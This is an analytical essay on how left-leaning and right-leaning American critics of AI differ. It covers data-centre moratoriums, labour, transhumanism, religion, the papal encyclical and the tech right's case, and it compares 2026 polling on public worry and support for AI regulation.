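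Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that met certain conditions. Those laws would have to prevent new centres from raising consumers' electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies. They would also have to let nearby communities reject the centres and require the centres to create union jobs. For AI more broadly, the laws would have to require federal approval of products before release, prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public. The bill would also prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

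Several of these conditions have nothing to do with buildings. The moratorium is a way to pressure the industry, since companies that cannot expand have a reason to accept rules they would otherwise fight. Gage describes the same strategy among the AI populists, who hope that slowing construction will make a wider set of policies politically possible, although some of them think data centres are the wrong issue to focus on. But the moratorium's conditions may be too hard to meet. While power grids still rely on gas, almost any large new data centre could be said to worsen climate change, so under a strict reading the moratorium would stay in force for years.

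Local campaigns have had more success than the federal bill. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had passed their own moratoriums, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In the November midterms, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

Unions of electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers oppose a moratorium because their members want to build the data centres. The bill offers them prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labour agreements, but only after construction resumes, so they would give up work now for benefits promised later. If work is essential to dignity, their claim is as good as that of a translator or truck driver who fears replacement. Supporters of the moratorium can answer that most construction jobs end when the building is finished, while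 the AI inside may keep displacing workers for decades.

The AFL-CIO has not settled the quarrel. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that its president, Liz Shuler, appeared beside Sanders in April 2026 to warn of AI's dangers to workers. But Gage notes that the federation has not brought its unions to a single position on AI. Neither its principles nor the Tech Institute's statement mentions data centres or the climate, so the federation avoids choosing between its members.

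### Is this an old agenda with a new excuse?

Much of this programme predates the present alarm about AI. Sanders introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2025), more than a year before his staff proposed it as a response to AI. Their report also calls for paid family leave, traditional pensions and a ban on stock buybacks, and the case for those would be much the same without AI. Gage writes that the AI populists regard surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as legitimate concerns and as "organizing gateways" to demands about wealth and power. An opponent can fairly object that AI is only an occasion for these demands, and that voters who fear deepfakes do not necessarily support redistributing corporate stock.

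The critics reply that AI makes an old problem worse, so a remedy shouldn't be rejected for being old. Brennan and colleagues write that AI works "to entrench existing power asymmetries, and to ratchet them up". Building the largest systems takes vast amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies control, and start-ups depend on the same companies to reach customers. Employers who adopt AI can watch workers more closely and replace them more easily, so workers have less bargaining power. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) add in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* that policymakers are weakening labour protections at the same time.

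The reply is convincing for only some of the measures. One way to sort them is by whether the case for each gets stronger as AI improves. The case for bargaining rights does, because workers who are easier to replace have less leverage. The case for sharing AI profits does too, because the profits would grow. Paid leave and pensions may be good policy, but better AI does little to strengthen the argument for them. The objection also matters in practice, because a senator who wants data centres to pay for their own electricity but opposes a transfer of wealth cannot support the moratorium bill without accepting the transfer.

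### Present harm and the end of humanity

Left-leaning critics disagree about whether the law should also protect humanity from extinction. The distraction argument that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors made against the pause letter is about blame as well as attention. If the danger is a machine that acts on its own, the companies that build it can present themselves as the experts who will keep everyone safe, whereas they are the ones to restrain if the danger is their own conduct.

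Brennan and colleagues make a related argument about artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches humans across most mental tasks. They think claims that it will arrive soon make the industry's plans seem inevitable and discourage scrutiny. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that planning around distant dangers is impractical because the unknowns multiply as forecasters look further ahead. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares a conference on such threats to a church service for someone else's faith.

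Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution, as Sanders now argues. In a Senate speech on December 2, 2026, he accepted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", Giella reported. He warned that AI could "potentially wipe out all of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He is also sponsoring a ban on superintelligence. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labour federation, similarly called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" when the AFL-CIO launched its principles.

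Talk of extinction does not always crowd out attention to present harms. Sanders's moratorium bill cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and it also covers electricity bills, civil rights and wages. Sanders is only one politician, though, and researchers who compete for grants may see more of a trade-off. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was still separating real safety concerns from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims", and recommending established methods of risk assessment.

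### Has the left neglected advanced AI?

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of refusing to take AI seriously. He quoted four left-wing magazines to show that their writers believe chatbots only predict the next word and therefore cannot really think. He traced this idea to Bender, a linguist who holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning.

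Kagan-Kans replied that describing how something works doesn't show how much it matters. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, yet it warms the planet. He also thought that left-wing writers had little to propose because they were relying on the AI boom to collapse by itself. One of the magazines, n+1, predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, weeks before companies released three much stronger models. Progress has not stalled since, so Brennan and colleagues' 2025 emphasis on AI's failures at basic tasks is also out of date.

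Kagan-Kans was less convincing about jobs. He saw a contradiction in the claim that bosses are replacing workers with systems that cannot do the work, but an employer may well accept worse work if it costs less. Bender and Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con*, say that AI will not take people's jobs but will make the jobs worse, which is a coherent prediction even if it proves wrong. The laws workers need depend on whether AI can replace them. If it cannot, they mainly need protection from bad management, but if it can, they may also need a new source of income.

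In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, the technology writer Brian Merchant answered critics who call the left ignorant. He pointed to the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly for limits on AI, to successful campaigns against data centres, and to state AI laws in New York, Colorado and California. He suspected that these critics want to change the terms of the debate. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he described AI as part of a centuries-old struggle in which employers use machines as leverage over workers. On this view, a machine can do harm even if it isn't intelligent.

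Merchant was right about the left's influence, and the November votes on data centres strengthened his case, although many Republicans oppose the centres too. Kagan-Kans was right that much left-wing writing had underestimated the technology. The year's events also support his view that left-of-centre politicians were doing better than the intellectuals. In *The left need sharper AI politics*, a New York Times columnist complained that the alternatives to a dark AI future existed "mostly as signalling without much of an agenda". That is no longer a fair description of the left in Congress, given Sanders's bills on data centres, public ownership and superintelligence.

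Catherine Bracy is a progressive organizer at TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 groups working on AI policy in California. She thinks both sides of the argument about AI miss a political problem. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that AI is already changing society, so the left needs a programme whether or not human-level AI is near. She writes that the most compelling argument she had heard for regulating AI came from Steve Bannon. She thinks the left has policies but talks about them in terms such as "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", which mean little to most people. Parents worry about a chatbot that holds their child's attention, and many people wonder what is left for humans to do.

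## What do right-leaning critics want AI regulation to protect?

Steve Bannon, whose case for regulating AI impressed Bracy, treats the future of human beings as a religious question. In an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, he said that the Holy Spirit gives people their likeness to God, and warned that men now trying to do God's work themselves were "summoning the demon". Joe Allen, an editor of Bannon's *War Room* podcast who has written a book on transhumanism, said in Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) that Bannon does not mean it literally when he calls Musk and other technology billionaires the four horsemen of the apocalypse. But Allen thought Bannon was much more literal in calling transhumanism a blasphemy.

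Allen describes transhumanism as a quest to go "beyond the human", according to Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming*. Transhumanism was a main target at the National Conservatism Conference of September 2025, a gathering of nationalist and mostly religious conservatives in Washington. Debates about technology at earlier conferences had dealt with censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025).

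### A human nature that technology should not remake

Hawley argued against transhumanism at the conference. He began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who found a plant that would keep him young forever and then lost it to a serpent. Hawley drew the moral that human limits are good for people, because weakness teaches them humility and suffering teaches them compassion. He also argued that nobody has a right to rule others, since nobody is a god.

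Hawley argued that transhumanists despise the limits everyone shares and so come to despise ordinary people, especially those who live by physical labour. As evidence he quoted Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took the "few" to be an elite that would leave everyone else behind. That reading is unfair, because Huxley wrote in the same essay that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". But the worry about an elite does not depend on Huxley. If genetic enhancement is expensive, the rich will buy it first, and Hawley fears a caste system in which they rule over the unenhanced.

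The American Conservative, a magazine on the nationalist right, published a reply calling transhumanism "a fringe notion" that Hawley and others had picked to replace communism as the enemy. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat takes it more seriously. In a column reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Does humanity have a future in the virtual and AI age?* (2025), he says that many people closely involved with AI expect a godlike superintelligence and some kind of merger of human and machine. Both could be right, since transhumanism could be rare in the country as a whole but common among the people building AI.

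Hawley also argues that AI fulfils transhumanist goals, "whatever its boosters may believe", because it takes work from ordinary people and gives power to a few. But the harms he describes are unemployment and concentrated power, which a voter can oppose without having any view on transhumanism.

Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute told the conference that transhumanism was "an existential threat to human dignity", but she also said conservatives should not "cower in a Luddite crouch". According to Blaze Media, she accepts AI as a tool that helps people in their natural activities but rejects it as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. Her distinction is hard to write into law, because the same chatbot can quiz a student on a book or write the student's essay. Legislators would have to regulate particular uses, which are much harder to police than products.

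### Family, childhood and faith

*A Future for the Family*, published in First Things in January 2025, sets out ten principles for technology policy. Michael Toscano wrote it with four others. He directs the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage. The signatories included Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, and Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank.

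Toscano and his co-authors reason that families raise the next generation, so a nation that weakens them damages its own future. Engineers built most of today's technology for military, bureaucratic and corporate purposes, without considering families, and the market has not corrected this. The authors therefore want public policy to correct it.

Parents cannot easily avoid a device they dislike by refusing to buy it when the school requires it or every classmate has one. The Institute for Family Studies' *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* adds that federal investment helped to produce the internet, GPS and speech recognition on smartphones. If the government already pays to steer technology, it can hardly claim that it has no role in steering it.

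The principles go well beyond AI. They include holding companies accountable for designs that exploit children, moving screens out of the centre of the classroom, and opposing AI sexual companions. They favour curing disease but not pursuing radical life extension, and supporting women's natural ability to bear children without technology that bypasses it. They also call for changes to tax and labour law to make work more flexible and the household more productive. In the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right*, Toscano says that families should not merely have to protect themselves from technology, and invites technology companies to work with the pro-family movement.

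Protecting parental authority is a major aim of this programme. The Heritage Foundation's *Technology and the Human Person* (2026), by Bret Swanson and Jay Richards, points out that parents could mostly shield children from bad television, but social media often bypasses parents. Swanson and Richards expect AI to make this problem worse. Hawley calls protecting children the "lodestar" for AI rules and wants lawmakers to consider age checks for chatbots.

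Some religious critics also fear that AI endangers the soul. Bovard told Blaze Media that Silicon Valley's materialists cannot understand the "portals" to evil they may be opening. Her interviewer, Jon Stokes, a Christian who co-founded an AI company, compared talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. But he agreed that chatbots can feed depression and delusions, and objected to a small group of mostly secular engineers choosing the moral values that chatbots express.

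Legislators can do little about portals, but they can more easily address Stokes's complaint about who chooses the values. That complaint is part of the dispute over "woke AI". Swanson and Richards favour several competing AI systems, which would let a church or religious school choose one that suits its teaching.

### The worker as provider

Hawley argues that a man who cannot work cannot support a wife or children, and so is not free. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (June 2026), he added the Puritan idea that work is a calling, which gives people a place in their community as well as a wage. He therefore rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a solution to unemployment. "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem," he wrote. The Heritage Foundation likewise says a future without work would almost certainly be dystopian.

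Like the AFL-CIO, right-leaning critics tie work to dignity, but they also want work to make marriage and children possible. This can change who gets help first. Toscano and his co-authors would support jobs that pay a "family wage" in the industries AI hits hardest, especially those that "foster higher marriage rates". A union would more likely start with the workers who face the most layoffs, married or not.

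Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025) extends the argument to young people. It cites figures from Revelio Labs, a labour research firm, showing that postings for entry-level jobs fell by about 35% after January 2023, and blames AI for a significant part of the decline. It warns that young people who miss out on early experience may never become secure enough to start a family. Stokes thinks many of the layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI resulted from earlier overhiring, though he also says his own company no longer hires junior programmers.

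At the conference Hawley proposed reserving most jobs for humans. He said only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatments or act as legal agents. Companies would also have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine. Reserving jobs goes further than any of the AFL-CIO's eight policies. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and if driverless vehicles prove safer than human drivers, banning them would protect truckers' jobs but lead to deaths that could have been prevented. Hawley did not discuss this. In his 2026 article he asked for much less on jobs. He wanted the government to study the labour market and pay to help workers adapt.

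### Free speech and self-government

Many conservatives came to distrust technology companies because of what the companies removed from social media. Swanson and Richards say that governments and platforms, claiming to fight misinformation, ran the broadest censorship effort in American history. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the federal government's alleged role because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused their injuries. Swanson and Richards expect even louder demands to censor AI.

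A law could protect conservatives' speech by restraining either the government or companies. The Heritage Foundation worries mostly about the government. Hawley complains that technology companies decide who may speak, and he wants to repeal Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. But repeal could lead websites to delete more posts, including conservative ones, to avoid being sued.

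Hawley and Bannon both see AI as a test of whether Americans govern themselves. Hawley describes Festus, a Missouri town of about 14,000 people, where the council approved a $6 billion data centre after residents spent hours questioning it. A few weeks later voters removed every council member who was up for reelection. Hawley wants binding rules that make such centres supply their own power and protect local water and household electricity rates. Sanders's moratorium bill includes some of the same demands.

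In May 2026, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before release. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Hawley writes that "a country governed by experts is not a republic". But voters do not elect the specialists who would test the systems either, so government approval would make release decisions more democratic only if elected officials set the standard and were accountable for it.

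Self-government can also conflict with liberty. The Heritage Foundation recounts a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. The company's contract barred the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on all lawful uses and went on to treat the company as a supply chain risk. People who think elected governments should make such decisions have reason to side with the department, while those who fear surveillance, as Hawley does, have reason to want the company's limits.

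### A papal letter for both parties

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He chose to sign it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the Industrial Revolution. *Rerum Novarum* supported workers' associations and a living wage, but it also defended private property against socialism and stressed a father's duty to provide for his children. Left and right have both drawn on it ever since.

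Both left and right can draw on the new encyclical. Leo writes that technology is not "inherently evil", but "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate, and use it". Richards (2026), writing from the right in *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ Is One We All Need to Hear*, welcomes this as what the Church has always taught. Left-leaning critics can cite the same sentence because it mentions those who finance technology, which draws attention to the owners. Leo also calls for regulation that curbs "the distorting effects of technological power", which suits both Sanders and Hawley.

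Both sides can cite his claims about human dignity just as easily. Leo writes of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human", which right-leaning critics can use against transhumanism and left-leaning critics against employers who treat people as replaceable parts. The American bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes that line in its ten steps for keeping AI at the service of humanity, one of which is to promote the dignity of work. A union could cite that step to demand a say over automation, and Hawley could cite it to argue for keeping breadwinners in their jobs. Opponents of data centres will like the call for care of creation, though many nationalists will dislike the call for international cooperation.

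Readers can also quote popes selectively. Swanson and Richards stress Leo's remark that the issue "is not limited to regulation" and warn against haste. They also quote John Paul II's description of technology as man's ally, but in the same passage of his 1981 encyclical on work, he added that it can become almost an enemy when it supplants the worker. Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026) describes Leo's letter as aspirational and unlikely to drive legislation, though already influential in conversations about AI.

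### The tech right's case, and the populist answer

On the day Hawley spoke at the conference, Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked Trump for being "pro-business, pro-innovation" at an event down the street, according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*. By January 2026, a White House correspondent had counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI, according to *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026). Marc Andreessen led the one that wanted faster development.

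Andreessen argues first from liberty. He says the Biden administration nearly limited AI to two or three heavily regulated, government-approved companies, and the Heritage Foundation reports that this alarm moved much of Silicon Valley towards Trump in 2024. The argument should trouble populists because it appeals to their own experience. Officials who must approve every powerful model gain leverage over what the public hears from it, and large companies can afford the approval process more easily than their challengers.

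Andreessen also argues that AI will bring economic growth. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that machines make goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things and so creates new and better-paid jobs. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win global dominance in AI. American rules would not slow Chinese companies, so they could leave an authoritarian government with the stronger technology and army. Accelerationists expect people to fight dangerous AI with good AI.

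The populists answer that people can lose their liberty to companies as well as to governments. Hawley lists what companies already know about their users and calls the past twenty years a one-way transfer of power. On growth, he accepts that automation may create new opportunities, but says the people it harms are rarely those who gain from it. Globalization is evidence for his view, and Swanson and Richards, who support much of the tech right's programme, admit that conservatives did a poor job of anticipating how it would hurt some workers and towns.

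Toscano told the conference that, under the China argument, Americans would have to give up everything, including a happier future for their children, to win. This is a good reason not to treat victory as the only goal, but it does not show that the country could safely fall behind. Bannon's allies compare AI to aviation and nuclear systems, which need strict safety rules. The aviation comparison helps their case, since the United States led that industry for decades under close regulation. The nuclear comparison helps less, because the tech right can point out that American utilities have ordered few new reactors since the 1970s.

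The populists have not yet found a good way to reconcile regulatory approval with competition. Toscano and his co-authors favour open-source software because it makes families less dependent on distant powers. But anyone can alter an open model after its release, so a regulator who must vouch for its safety will be reluctant to approve it. Bannon's letter and the family statement therefore conflict on this point.

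The feud is also partly about manners. Leo wrote on X that innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of creation" and asked AI's builders for moral discernment. Andreessen could have endorsed the first point. Chronicles reports that he instead replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. The magazine also puts Vice President JD Vance in the transhumanist camp, partly because he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That uses the term too broadly, since a person can oppose safety rules without wanting to transcend the human body.

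The America First Policy Institute's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (2026) tries to combine the populist and tech-right programmes. It proposes basing policy on economic abundance, work augmented by AI, child protection and national security. Both groups could accept these goals until two of them conflict. For example, where driverless trucks cost less than drivers, replacing the drivers would increase abundance but eliminate their jobs.

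### Would this write one religion into law?

In *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, published in First Things, Hawley asks whether Americans can "keep this republic under God" and traces the nation's moral covenant to Puritans who sailed for New England in 1630. An atheist, a Hindu, or a Christian who sees nothing wrong with living to 150 may ask why that covenant should limit their medicine or software. Gabriel's objection to building AI on a single moral doctrine applies here too. The family statement is most open to this objection on reproduction and death, where even believers disagree. Many Jewish authorities, for example, permit in vitro fertilization.

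Defenders of the programme reply that every regulation assumes some view of what is good for people. A legislator who shortens the working week assumes that leisure is worth having, and one who leaves AI companions to the market assumes that people should get whatever they will pay for. Berlin made much the same point about limits on liberty. *Stop Hacking Humans*, published in The New Atlantis, argues that Americans once expected law to help in "preserving and protecting the human person" from those who profit from a preference for ease.

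The reply is correct that no law is neutral, but right-leaning critics also need to show that people outside the faith have reasons of their own to accept a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws, which had Christian origins, because they had come to serve the secular purpose of a common day of rest. Much of the right's programme passes a similar test, since people can support testing dangerous models, making data centres pay for their power or punishing companies whose chatbots harm children without relying on theology. Less is also at stake because Toscano and his co-authors mostly ask the government to favour some technologies over others, which leaves people freer than a ban would.

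Radical life extension is a harder case. Hawley's fear of an enhanced ruling caste is a secular reason to worry about it, but giving everyone the treatment would address that fear as well as a ban would. To justify a ban, he would need his claim that mortality is good for people, which many citizens bound by the law would not believe.

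## How far do voters on the left and right disagree about AI?

Few voters will have read Hawley's speeches or the AFL-CIO's principles, and one poll suggests that voters on the left and right may be closer together than the people who speak for them. On February 19 and 20, 2026, the Future of Life Institute, the safety group behind the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 1,004 likely voters online and asked them to choose between two visions of AI. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 80% chose Statement A and 10% chose Statement B.

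Under Statement A, AI serves people without replacing them and humans stay in charge. Society prevents concentrations of power, protects children and relationships, upholds strong privacy rights and holds companies accountable for harm. Under Statement B, AI progress moves fast and governments avoid heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets determine what works.

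Large majorities of people who voted for Kamala Harris (89%) and Donald Trump (73%) in 2024 chose Statement A. Only 14% of Trump voters preferred Statement B. The 16-point gap between the two groups on Statement A is probably real, since the margin of error is 4.7 points for the whole sample and roughly 6.6 for a group half that size.

### The trouble with bundled statements

A voter who likes Statement A on balance has to accept all six of its parts. Suppose 80 of every 100 voters choose it, each of them wants only three of the parts, and all the parts are equally popular. Each part then has 40 supporters, which is less than a majority, even though 80 voters chose the whole statement.

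The institute also asked about principles one at a time, and the answers rule out anything so extreme. Agreement ranged from 69%, for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, to 85%, for giving humans the authority to override AI systems. But people taking surveys tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, particularly when the statements mention no drawbacks. For example, 77% agreed that AI content that could pass for human work must carry a clear label, but a voter who likes labels in principle could still dislike all three of the label laws from New York, California and the EU.

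Some of the narrower questions also combined several ideas. In one, 73% chose the view that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children deserve extra protection. The examples of relationships were family, friends, faith and community, so an atheist who valued friends and a churchgoer who valued faith could both choose this view.

The sponsor also had a stake in the result. The institute published the Pro-Human AI Declaration the following month, and the poll tested the Declaration's principles. Statement B leaves out the tech right's most popular arguments, such as better medicine, cheaper goods and competition with China. A Fox News poll from December 2025 did offer voters a reason for speed, which was to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 still wanted careful development, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid development. Statement B might therefore have won some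 more support if it had made a better case for speed, but probably nothing near a majority.

A larger problem is that Statement B is close to the programme of the tech right. The poll shows that few voters, including few Trump voters, want that programme. It is much weaker evidence that left-leaning and right-leaning critics agree with each other, because a union member who wants bargaining rights and a religious conservative who wants fathers to keep their jobs would both choose Statement A.

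### Who is worried?

Independent polls confirm that worry about AI crosses party lines. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited people. He left out opt-in online polls, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel.

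More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys. In the largest, Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Among Democrats, 56% were more concerned than excited, compared with 49% of Republicans.

Democrats have only recently become the more worried party. In Pew's survey a year earlier, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Before that, Republicans had been the more concerned party every year since 2021.

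Other surveys from 2026 also find Democrats more worried, by widely varying margins. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked how AI would affect the country over the next decade. The polling company YouGov asked about the pace of AI in late May (YouGov, 2026) and again in July (*Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*). In September it asked how serious the risks were (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Later that month the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 randomly recruited adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

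| Source | Date in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | AI's effect will be negative | 45% | 38% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Roser, using Pew data | June 22–28 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| YouGov | July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
| YouGov | September 18–21 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
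| Labow, using AP-NORC data | September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The rows do not form a single trend because the questions differ. The gap is widest on whether the risks are "very serious", an answer that people with strong feelings tend to choose. Majorities of both parties agreed on every question about speed. The two YouGov questions on speed are the easiest to compare. The gap between them grew from 5 points to 12, mostly because fewer Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov uses the kind of opt-in panel that Roser avoids, but any bias in the panel was probably similar in both months.

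The change is clearer on human extinction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Most liberals now share a fear that some of the left's best-known AI critics dismiss as a distraction.

Liberals may have reacted to Trump's support for the industry, or to the year's news about misbehaving AI agents. Neither explanation is complete, since many of Trump's opponents had other reasons to distrust technology companies, and conservatives read about the same agents.

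How many people say they fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could reasonably be concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which only 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct.

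Jain's poll also found that just 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, which gives politicians little reason to act on voters' worries about it. The poll ended on June 3, before the autumn's warnings about rogue AI agents, so the share may have grown.

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of adults were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Most of the public therefore shares Gebru and her co-authors' emphasis on what people and corporations do with AI, even while fearing for human survival.

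### Support for some regulation

Republicans came to support regulating AI later than Democrats did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between them.

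These officials disagreed more about policy than about what AI would do. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of the risks and benefits. Across both parties, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation, and far more officials expected AI to reduce local jobs than to increase them. But Democrats were more supportive of most of the proposed remedies, including higher corporate taxes, stronger antitrust rules, a stronger safety net and audits of hiring software.

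Overall, most officials supported remedies such as stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining (76%). A universal basic income, which Hawley also rejects, was the only remedy that most opposed, by 58% to 24%. The survey reflects an earlier stage in the debate, and local officials are not typical voters, but it shows that people who expect the same effects from AI can still disagree about policy.

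By 2026, majorities of voters in both parties wanted AI regulation. In March, Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI. The gap is small, and most other polls show more support among Democrats. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of adults, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

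These questions don't specify what the regulation would require. When Quinnipiac asked whether the country should establish "guardrails" for AI, 91% called it important, but a guardrail can be anything from a voluntary code to a ban. Its next question was better because it included both a specific rule and a drawback. Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 86% of adults said yes. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

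The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported on a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules. In the poll, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans said they would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. Bannon's allies and Sanders have both proposed this kind of approval. However, the poll question didn't mention any drawbacks of a review or specify who would conduct it.

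Voters disagree about who should regulate AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president. The three government options together drew 61%, about twice the share for self-regulation, but no single body had the support of a third of voters. The near-tie between the states and Congress matters most for legislation, because the dispute over preemption is about which of them should decide.

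Neither party has most people's trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Fox News (2026) reported that voters asked in April to choose between the parties favored the Democrats by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error.

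### Does ideology matter in other countries?

The best evidence that AI regulation is not a left-right issue comes from an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first asked people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "AI requires regulation". Average support was high in every country, and left-right ideology had no significant effect on it.

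The researchers then showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features independently of people's views, they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

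Safety mattered most. People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation, about four times the gap on either of the other features. Ideology made no difference here either. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety, while people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs cared less about it.

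This design avoids some of the weaknesses of a bundled poll because it separates the effect of each feature. But the result on ideology pools all seven countries, and the left in China or Brazil differs from the left in America. A gap between American liberals and conservatives could disappear in the average. The survey also came before the parties moved apart in 2026. None of the invented proposals specified whom the rule would protect, so a voter who wanted safety for children and one who wanted it for minority job applicants could choose the same proposal.

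### What should the rules protect?

AP-NORC came closer to asking about values when it asked adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same of protecting American workers. About half rated promoting innovation highly. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated each of these three goals highly.

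The parties disagreed on the other goals. Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm, and Republicans to economic growth and competition with China. These goals are the most likely to conflict over data centres. A Republican voter who puts growth first may be hard to persuade that the country should stop building them.

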